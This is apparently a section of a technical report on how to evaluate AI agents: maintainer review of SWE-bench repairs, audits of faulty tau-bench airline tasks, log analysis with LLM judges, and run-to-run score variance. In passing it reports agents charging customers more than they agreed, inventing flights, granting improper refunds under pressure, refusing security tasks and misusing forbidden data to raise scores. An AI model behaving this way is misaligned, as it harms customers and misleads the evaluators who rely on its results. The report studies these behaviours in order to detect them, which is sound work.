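An agent can also do the work itself, break no rules, pass every test and still produce something its users don't want. METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, is the best evidence for this in programming. It found that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that passed the tests, though this estimate depends on how the researchers adjusted for inconsistent reviewers.

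Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents and 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided each agent's approval rate by 0.68. For example, an agent with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The agents' adjusted scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

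The maintainers rejected repairs for three main reasons. Some repairs didn't fix the reported bug or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. METR found that GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did. To check whether the maintainers were being too strict, the researchers also counted a repair as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The agents' scores were still only about half of their scores on the automatic tests.

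The difference is larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. The exact ratio is uncertain because few of the tasks are long. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so today's agents may do better.

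Maintainers' approval is not a perfect measure of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written and projects had accepted as improvements in speed or efficiency. Nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. The researchers could check the tests for 28 of the changes, and 17 of those came with tests that also passed on the old code, so the tests could not show that the change had helped. Reviewers can notice poor style or a misunderstanding of the project by reading a patch, but they have to run the program to find out whether it is faster.

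### Grading the path or the product

Anthropic prefers to grade what an agent produces, while Kirgis and colleagues want a benchmark to predict behaviour elsewhere. Which side is right depends on the case.

Anthropic's advice works well when a rule about how the agent does a task has little effect on the result. If an agent gives a customer accurate information and makes the right change, few people would want to fail it for putting a message and a tool call in the same step. The advice also works when the user only needs the result. One AutoLab task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a published network that is known to be optimal, and its transcript shows no search of its own. An engineer who needed such a network would have no reason to complain, and might be annoyed if the agent spent time rediscovering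 it.

Shao and colleagues count that trial as misleading because the score was supposed to show that the agent could discover a network. They are right about that claim, since the engineer can learn very little from the result about how the agent would handle a problem with no published answer. Kirgis and colleagues ask more generally whether a success would survive a small change in the software, the environment or the model. A success that depends on copying a solution would not survive the removal of its source. The trial can still be good evidence that an agent with web access is useful, even though it is poor evidence that the agent can do original research.

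Anthropic is closer to its critics on this point than the slogan about products suggests. In its guide, Anthropic also tells engineers to design tasks that an agent can't pass without really solving the problem. Evaluators then have less need to check how the agent reached its result. CAISI has followed this approach by running its coding evaluations offline and limiting its security evaluations to approved websites and software packages.

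Closing shortcuts may make an agent look less capable than it would be in practice, because it loses some of its usual tools. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example. CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it. It now permits that but still forbids looking up a finished attack. It recommends that evaluators state exactly the rules they intend to enforce and, if violations are common, have an LLM judge fail the trials in which agents break them. This is similar to Cao's gate, but it covers only rules that the agent was told about.

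Kirgis and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut, and CAISI's experience supports them. CAISI found the gaps in its rules by reading transcripts of evaluations it had already run. Even an evaluator who wants to score only the final outcome therefore needs to inspect some of the agent's steps.

In customer service, part of the disagreement comes from defining the outcome too narrowly. The outcome includes the information the customer receives as well as the changed booking, so a traveller who expects a 5 pm departure and finds an 11 pm flight has received a bad result. A grader can compare the agent's statements with the records, regardless of which tool the agent called first. This would cover the false statements about data and policy that made up most of the violations in the airline tasks where Kimi and Mistral succeeded.

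The $209 charge is a harder case for grading only the final outcome. The booking was correct, and the agent's message after the change gave the right price, but the customer had agreed to pay $69. A grader can see this fault only by comparing what the customer approved with what the agent did next. A grader also has to check the agent's steps to see that it skipped a required identity or eligibility check. Grading the path is clearly right in these cases.

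The rejected software repairs don't fit neatly on either side, because METR's maintainers graded the finished code, but more thoroughly than the tests did. Tests can also favor one approach over others. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. An evaluator who uses such tests can follow Anthropic's advice exactly and still penalize creative solutions.

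When a task has binding rules, evaluators can report more than one score. *AutoOntologyBench* reports the share of tasks completed and, separately, the share completed without a forbidden change. Cao and colleagues likewise publish both ordinary and gated scores. The gap between the two scores is most useful when broken down by type of violation, since a company would respond very differently to unauthorised charges than to badly formatted messages.

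## Reading many transcripts: the audit of τ-bench Airline

CAISI found gaps in its own rules by reading old transcripts, but one transcript isn't enough to tell how common a problem is. *Log analysis* is the systematic study of many transcripts. Researchers define a label, such as "the agent refused the task", apply it to every transcript, usually with an LLM judge, and check a sample of the labels against human readers' judgments. Kirgis and colleagues used log analysis on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and concluded that half of them were faulty.

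### The search for faulty tasks

The audit started with trials by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the same simple scaffold. A task was suspicious if its success rate across all the agents was below 5%, or if the more capable agents had a higher relative failure rate on it. If the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, an agent that follows the policy fails, while a less careful one may pass.

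The researchers used these patterns to write and refine a rubric, a written procedure for assigning a label. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then applied it to failed trials using Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce for searching large sets of transcripts. The judges were given the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and had to decide whether the agent had complied with the policy, whether it had reasonably done what the customer asked, and whether a fault in the task best explained the failure. They flagged a task only if all three answers were yes, and they had to cite evidence from the transcript. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

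They confirmed faults in 25 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. Several keys included a cancellation that the policy forbids.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions. One didn't specify how the customer wanted to pay.
- Eight had database or grading errors. In one, a date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the agent's tool returned. In another, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

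Without these tasks, the models' average pass^5, the probability that all five trials of a task succeed, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

### Testing the rise

The original 20.8% is the average of the scores for the 25 removed tasks and the 25 remaining ones, so the removed tasks must have had a pass^5 of about 1.6%. If their pass^5 had been zero, removing them would have raised the score to 41.6%, so the actual rise is almost as large as removing 25 tasks could produce.

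Removing tasks that agents fail can raise the score this much even if the tasks are sound. Suppose an agent always passes 10 of 50 sound tasks and never passes the other 40. Removing 25 of those 40 would raise its pass^5 from 20% to 40%. Kirgis and colleagues started their search for faults with tasks that agents failed, so removing tasks would have raised the score in any case. Their claim that the benchmark hid about half of the agents' ability therefore depends on the manual check showing that the tasks were faulty and not just hard.

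Anyone can repeat that check for most of the 25 tasks without knowing the scores. For example, if the policy forbids a cancellation that the answer key requires, the task is faulty even if every agent passes. Most of the nine policy conflicts and eight database or grading errors can be confirmed this way. The eight ambiguous tasks leave more room for disagreement, because it can be difficult to tell a hard instruction from an unclear one.

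Scores on Princeton's leaderboard suggest that many of the faulty tasks were not impossible. The 13 agents on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* passed an average of 44% of trials on all 50 tasks. The average is 62% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out 24 tasks, so agents must have passed about 25% of trials on the excluded tasks. The list of excluded tasks is one shorter than Kirgis and colleagues' list, but the comparison suggests that agents sometimes passed the faulty tasks and hardly ever did so five times in a row. That would happen if, for example, the result depended on which of two credit cards the simulated customer named. A sound but difficult task could produce the same pattern, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish faulty tasks from difficult ones.

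### What other readers found

A separate audit by researchers at Amazon provides better evidence. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this work only after finishing their own analysis, and then compared the results for the airline tasks.

| Who flagged the tasks | Tasks flagged | Of these, on the list of 25 |
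|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, final manual list | 25 | 25 |
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 35 | 23 |

Two random lists of 25 and 24 tasks from the 50 would share about 12, so an overlap of 20 is strong evidence that both teams were finding real faults. Between them, the teams flagged 29 different tasks, so a fair estimate is that 20 to 29 of the 50 are faulty. Some of the disagreement looks like oversight. For example, two tasks have the same fault, a compensation certificate that the policy allows only after a change or cancellation, but Cuadron and colleagues flagged only one of them.

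The Amazon team also repaired the tasks instead of removing them. They corrected answer keys, accepted more than one valid ending for some tasks, and added detail to the customers' instructions, 31 of which they considered underspecified. They then ran three models three times each on both the original and repaired tasks and averaged the results for each model on each version.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
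|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

All 50 tasks remain, so dropping difficult tasks can't explain these gains. GPT-5 moved from last place to first, which fits the pattern Kirgis and colleagues used as a warning sign. Anthropic's separate corrections to the airline tasks also raised scores and changed the gaps between models.

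The repairs may have made some tasks easier as well as fairer, since a customer who gives fuller instructions is easier to serve. The results are also success rates for single trials, so they don't confirm that pass^5 would double. They do support the main conclusion that faults in the benchmark, as well as hard tasks, kept scores down. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors limited scores to about 70% for the airline but about 92% in retail, where the repairs raised the three models' scores by only 3 to 9 points.

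Princeton's count of 24 faulty tasks shouldn't be treated as a third audit, because the Princeton leaderboard comes from the same university group as Kirgis and both pages link to the Amazon paper.

The judges in the Kirgis audit looked only at failed trials, so they couldn't find faults that let an agent pass wrongly. Cao and colleagues found some of these faults in the airline successes they reread. In one of these successes, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that couldn't be cancelled, then to change it, then to add insurance. GPT-5 correctly refused all three requests and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking.

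The trial passed. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, the booking would have changed the database and the trial would have failed, even though the policy allows new bookings. On the same task, Mistral-Large-3 agreed to the forbidden cancellation and invented a flight. It also passed, because the conversation ended before it could cancel anything. An audit therefore has to include successful trials to find both wrongful passes and wrongful failures.

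### Customers who press for exceptions

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score on the 25 sound tasks means an agent is ready to serve real customers. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. An LLM judge looked for trials in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Its rubric excluded violations that the customer's pressure didn't cause, such as cancelling the wrong reservation.

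Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The ordinary score counts an improper refund as a failure but doesn't show why the agent failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have lost more points in other ways, and a company might prefer those failures to giving away money.

The difference could matter more after release than it does on the benchmark, because customers who learn that an agent gives in have a reason to keep pressing. This concern led the researchers to predict that some models with good scores would fail catastrophically in real use. The evidence for that prediction is limited, since five trials of 13 tasks give only 65 conversations per model. If one model gave in 4 times and another 16 times, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 11, and the true uncertainty would be greater because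 trials of the same task tend to resemble each other. The paper also reports precision and recall for the fault-finding judges, but not for the judge that labelled persuasion. The result is a good reason to test agents for susceptibility to pressure, though it gives a poor estimate of how much models differ.

### From a question to a checked label

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis: define what the analysis is meant to test, make sure the record is complete, check the labels against human judgment, and relate the labels to outcomes. Dubois and colleagues describe a similar seven-step process and illustrate it with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reading and labelling logs.

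The purpose of the analysis determines which errors matter most. If researchers want to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading, but a missed case could be serious, so they should search broadly and check each hit by hand. If they want to know whether some behaviour makes failure more likely, missed cases and false alarms can both bias the answer.

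A complete record includes everything the agent received before it started. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind Princeton's leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench's airline tasks with an agent from the benchmark's official code repository. The agent's instructions included a few worked examples, and log analysis later revealed that some were actual test tasks. By then, the team had spent about $1,000 on trials that it had to discard. The examples came from a fixed file, so reading a single transcript carefully before the main run might have been enough to find the leak.

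Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts before writing a *scanner*, an automatic method for finding a pattern in logs. In their example, scores were unexpectedly low on Cybench, the set of security puzzles. In some low-scoring transcripts, the agent called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A keyword search missed some refusals, so the researchers gave an LLM judge four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal.

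They also advise on how to instruct such a judge. It should explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the relevant lines, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. The instructions should state clearly that the job is to grade, since some judges start doing the task they are reading about. Evaluators who switch to a different judge model have to validate the whole scanner again.

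A researcher labelled 400 transcripts to test the refusal scanner, which reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up by claiming that a task was unsolvable, and it broadened the definition of avoidance to include this behaviour. The change was sensible, but the 0.998 applies to the earlier definition. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating the final rubric on transcripts that nobody used to refine it. Their own τ-bench audit used the same 50 tasks to refine and validate the rubric, though this matters less there because people, not the judges, produced the final list.

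Good labels help evaluators separate different reasons for the same low score. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 security puzzles. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said they couldn't solve the task with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. All of these failures would look like a lack of ability in a pass rate, but a different prompt or scaffold might fix some of them.

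### Relating labels to outcomes

A behaviour that appears in most failures may have little to do with why the agent failed. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one tool error in 97.7% of failed trials and in every successful one. A trial counted as successful if the agent solved at least one part of a problem. Someone who read only the failed transcripts might blame the tools.

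On AssistantBench, the live-web benchmark, obstacles such as browser crashes were recorded in 56% of failures and 2% of successes. Much of this association comes from the label's definition. The rubric applied the label only if the agent never submitted a final answer, and a trial without an answer can hardly succeed.

Cuadron and colleagues' analysis of τ-bench has a similar weakness. They compared the number of actions in each trial with the number in a successful reference trial. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changes data reduced the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing look-up. This finding supports their proposal to ask the customer for confirmation before every change, but the difference is partly a result of the grading method. τ-bench grades the database, so an unnecessary change usually causes a failure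 and an unnecessary look-up doesn't.

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to start by comparing how often a label occurs in successful and failed trials. If agents cheat only in trials that fail anyway, for instance, the cheating hasn't inflated the score. Larger studies can use regression to account for differences between models and tasks. Even then, evaluators need an experiment to show that changing the behaviour would change the result.

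### How many transcripts to read

If a behaviour occurs in a share r of trials, the probability of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen transcripts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

A behaviour that occurs in 2% of trials has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 transcripts. If a reader finds no cases in 50, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, using the usual 95% limit. For a reader who finds no cases in n transcripts, this limit is roughly 3/n.

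| Transcripts read | Chance of seeing a 2% behaviour | Highest plausible rate if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

Finding nothing wrong in one transcript therefore rules out almost nothing. But one transcript is enough to prove that something can happen, and it will reveal any visible fault that affects every trial, such as the leaked examples.

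These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one of 50 tasks has a faulty answer key, and the evaluator has ten trials of each task. The fault affects 2% of the trials, all from the same task. Reading all ten trials of five randomly chosen tasks gives only a 10% chance of including the faulty one. Reading one trial of each task also takes 50 transcripts and is certain to include it. An evaluator looking for faulty tasks should therefore spread the reading across tasks.

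Evaluators can find problems faster by choosing suspicious transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading trials that nearly ran out of steps, successes that took unusually few steps, and tasks whose results varied widely between trials. They also recommend including transcripts of different lengths and reading only the beginning and end of some to cover more transcripts. But a sample of suspicious cases overstates how common a problem is unless the evaluator corrects for how the cases were chosen.

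For example, an evaluator might have 100 failures and 900 successes and read 50 of each. Each sampled failure then represents two trials, and each sampled success represents 18. If the behaviour appears in ten of the sampled failures and one of the sampled successes, the estimate is 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38 cases in 1,000 trials, or 3.8%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 11 cases in 100 transcripts, or 11%.

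An LLM judge can read all 1,000 transcripts, but when the behaviour is rare, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 20 transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its flags will be correct. The judge is still useful, because people can check 67 transcripts much more easily than 1,000, but the raw number of flags would be more than three times the true number of cases.

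Finding out how many cases the judge missed is harder. If people read 50 of the 933 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, there could still be about 54 cases among the rest. This helps explain why Kapoor and colleagues checked only whether flagged cases were correct. People confirmed 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark, but that rate doesn't measure how many cases the judge missed. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample as an open question.

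### The cost of reading and the problem of judging the judge

One objection to log analysis is its cost. A transcript can be a million tokens long, and refining a rubric requires an expensive model to read many transcripts several times. An evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more by adding tasks or trials.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a transcript costs much less than producing it. An agent typically rereads its growing transcript before every step. If the transcript grows evenly over 100 steps, the agent processes about 50 times its final length, while a judge processes it once per reading. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which narrows the gap, but reading still costs less. This leaves out people's time, which may cost more, since the labels depend on human checks.

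Whether to read transcripts or run more trials depends on what the evaluator needs to find out. More trials, however many, would not have revealed the leaked examples or the wrong answer keys, which took a few hours of reading to find. If the benchmark is sound and two agents are only a few points apart, reading more transcripts won't show which is better, and the money should go on more tasks and trials.

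A deeper objection to log analysis is that evaluators who use an LLM judge because they don't trust the benchmark's grader then need a way to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one defined behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still judge transcripts competently.

Their own audit only partly supports this answer. The two judges found 92% and 96% of the tasks on the researchers' final list, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's were wrong by the same standard. Accepting GPT-5's labels without review would have meant declaring 70% of the benchmark faulty. The judges needed people to correct them even though they had the answer key, which judges usually lack when they decide whether an agent completed a task. The recall figures may also be too high, because the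 researchers made their list after seeing what the judges had flagged.

People disagree too, and the two manual audits reached different conclusions on nine of the 50 tasks. But each reported fault includes a specific claim. In one task, for example, the claim is that the answer key books a ticket for Evelyn Wilson when the customer asked for one for Liam Wilson. Another reader can check this by comparing two lines, without trusting the judge or the researcher who reported it.

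Other people can do this kind of checking only if they can see the logs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their agents' logs, and several coding leaderboards now release theirs. Kirgis and colleagues expect many developers to object that publication would expose test answers, trade secrets or private data. They suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

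## Sixty thousand SWE-bench runs: how far a score moves by chance

Two equally good agents can score a few points apart on a sound benchmark. To judge such a gap, an evaluator needs to know how much a score varies when the agent stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, by putting twelve agent configurations through the whole benchmark ten times each, or 60,000 trials in total. They call one trial of every task a *run*, and each run gives one score.

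### Ten scores for every agent

The twelve configurations combine three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after extra training on programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger model made for programming. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, to be as simple as possible. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. Each model ran in both scaffolds, at the temperature its developers recommend and again at zero.

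| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

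The figures after the ± are the standard deviations of the ten scores, in percentage points. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. A researcher who ran it once before a change and once after could report a five-point gain even if the change had no effect.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores vary more. Temperature 0 did delay the point at which two transcripts first differ. With nano-agent, the median first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview, and from the 9th to the 32nd for Qwen3-32B.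 Even the later splits typically came within the first 1% of the transcript, so the runs still had plenty of time to diverge further, as they did in the Django example.

Temperature 0 also reduced DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get a repeatable score may therefore measure a configuration that no user will run.

At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between the last two, about 37%, is the share of tasks on which five trials would give both passes and failures, so chance decides the result on those tasks. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%, so the tasks clearly differ in difficulty.

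*AgentLens* (2026), another evaluation of coding agents, found a similar pattern on a small scale. It ran one set-up based on the model GLM-5.1 five times. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results.

### Separating task differences from chance

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, an evaluator runs m trials of each, and the agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ. The share of successes on that task then has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. The benchmark score is the average of N such shares. If the trials are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the sum by N² gives

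variance from chance = q / (Nm)

where q is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. If the evaluator cares only about these N tasks, there is no other sampling error.

Usually, though, the tasks stand in for a wider set, such as software repairs in general. Another N tasks from the same source would have been a little easier or harder. If the success probabilities vary across the wider set with variance τ², this adds τ²/N:

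variance of the score = τ²/N + q/(Nm)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gets this result from the law of total variance, and Milletarì and Kundu derive the same result for agents. Extra trials raise m, which shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from chance, while extra tasks raise N, which shrinks both parts.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, τ² and q add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. We can therefore estimate both from the figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that q is about 0.113. The success rate is 0.344, so p(1 − p) is about 0.226 and τ² is also about 0.113. The standard errors of the agent's average score would then be as follows, in percentage points.

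| Trials of each task | For these 500 tasks | For tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.51 |

Ten runs cut the error for the 500 tasks by two thirds. They cut the error for repairs in general by only a quarter, and 90 more runs would barely reduce it further.

Even the figures in the right-hand column are optimistic, because they assume the tasks are independent draws from the wider set. Many SWE-bench tasks come from the same project, and an agent that handles Django's code well will probably do well on several of them. On a reading test in which several questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. More trials also can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, or for weak tests that let some bad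 repairs pass.

The formula shows another risk of lowering the temperature. Miller gives the example of true/false questions for which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. This eliminates the variation from chance, which repeated runs could have removed anyway, but it triples τ² from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce τ².

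### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator who can run B trials must choose the number of tasks, N, and the number of trials per task, m, so that Nm = B. The variance from chance is q/B for any split, so the choice affects only τ²/N. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible and to add trials only when the tasks run out. The split makes a large difference with 1,000 trials and the values estimated for DeepSWE-preview.

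| Tasks | Trials of each | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 7.6 points |

The rule assumes that adding a new task takes no more time or money than running another trial of an old one. That is true when an evaluator samples from a large existing benchmark, but a good new task can take an expert days to write. The rule also applies only to the average success rate, not to pass^k, which needs several trials of each task. With only one trial per task, the evaluator can't tell how much of the variation comes from the tasks and how much from chance, so two trials per task are a sensible minimum for planning a later experiment.

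Mustahsan and colleagues also give a formula that divides by the total number of trials, as though 64 attempts at one question were as informative as 64 questions. Their published confidence intervals are much wider than this formula would produce and are consistent with dividing by the number of questions instead, so the intervals are a better guide than the formula.

### How many runs a comparison needs

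Suppose two agents each complete n runs, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

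n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes nine runs per agent (2 × 2.1² ≈ 8.8, rounded up). On SWE-bench Verified that means 4,500 trials of each agent, and the experiment would still miss one in five real gains of this size.

With one run per agent, which Bjarnason and colleagues describe as standard practice, the standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is 2.1 points. If one agent were truly 2 points better, the difference would be statistically significant only about 16% of the time, and the better agent would score lower about 17% of the time.

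Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, so a 1-point gain takes 36. At this level of noise, separating typical neighbours near the top of the benchmark's leaderboard, which are about 0.3 points apart, would take nearly 400 runs of each. The formula gives only two runs for a 5-point gain, but it underestimates the number needed for large gains because it assumes that the evaluator already knows σ, which two runs can hardly establish.

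The study's models are weaker than today's best, so its standard deviations may not apply to them. An agent that scores 95% on 500 tasks can have a run-to-run standard deviation of at most about 1 point, because it fails so few tasks. But the gaps between the best agents also shrink as scores approach 100%.

Other benchmarks can be noisier. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) covers methods for improving agents automatically, where one run includes the whole improvement process. It calculates how many runs of each method would be needed to confirm the gains reported in nine papers. Confirming the median gain, 3.4 points, takes five runs on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Confirming a gain of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, takes 33 and 181 respectively.

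A team with only one task of its own also needs many runs, because it can't average out chance over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and scored the resulting programs by AUROC on a million flights the agents had never seen. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

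Three attempts were still worthwhile for a team that only wanted a good program. Choosing the best of three, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, misused data in ways the instructions forbade. Rejecting these runs matters because anyone who kept the top result without reading the code would have picked one of them.

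### Comparing agents task by task

The nine-run calculation applies only to the benchmark's 500 tasks. Both agents face the same tasks in every run, so the choice of tasks adds no random variation to the difference between their scores. That choice does matter if the claim is that one agent is better at software repairs in general. The evaluator should then use a *paired comparison*, which means subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and analyzing the differences.

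For two agents A and B with m trials of each task, the variance of the average difference is

(ω² + (q_A + q_B)/m) / N

where ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents. An evaluator who ignores the pairing has to use τ_A² + τ_B² in place of ω². When both agents find the same tasks hard, ω² is much smaller. The luck in A's trials has nothing to do with the luck in B's, so pairing does not reduce the part that comes from chance. Only more trials or more tasks can do that.

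*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how pairing and repetition work together. It compares two versions of a model, trained differently from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, which is still short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging helped a great deal because, for these two versions, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error from chance in a single run.

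Nine runs are too few for repairs in general, and how far they fall short depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose two agents have DeepSWE-preview's variances and a true gap of 2 points. If they are as alike as Wang's two versions, each needs 12 runs to reach 80% power for tasks of this kind. If their success probabilities correlate at 0.9 across tasks, each needs about 80. At a correlation of 0.8, no number of runs on 500 tasks would be enough, because the choice of tasks alone leaves too much uncertainty. A developer testing a small change to an agent can therefore learn a lot from repeated runs, but someone comparing two unrelated agents may need a larger benchmark.

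Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of Qwen3.8-27B before and after training shows why papers need to state what an error bar covers. In retail, the two success rates were 64.0% ± 4.1 and 67.9% ± 4.2. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the 3.9-point gap between them has a standard error of 5.9. The paper reports an error of only 0.8 for the same gap. With 20 trials per task, chance variation between trials of the same task would produce about that much error, so the figure seems to cover only these 98 tasks, not retail requests in general.

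When each agent has completed only one run, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks where one agent passed and the other failed. Suppose A alone solves 61 of the 500 tasks and B alone solves 51, which puts A two points ahead. The test statistic is

(|61 − 51| − 1)² / (61 + 51) = 0.72

and significance at the 5% level requires 3.84. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview itself would disagree on about as many tasks, 112 of the 500. With that many disagreements, A would have to be 22 tasks ahead, or 4.4 points.

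A paired test needs the results for each task, which many announcements leave out. Wang compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and offers a rule of thumb for such cases. When two models of similar ability are each run once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is their approximate score and N is the number of tasks. For scores around 34% on 500 tasks, this gives 2.1 points, so readers can treat a gap of less than about 4 points as inconclusive.

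### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting a single number for how the variance of individual trials divides between tasks and chance. The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + q)

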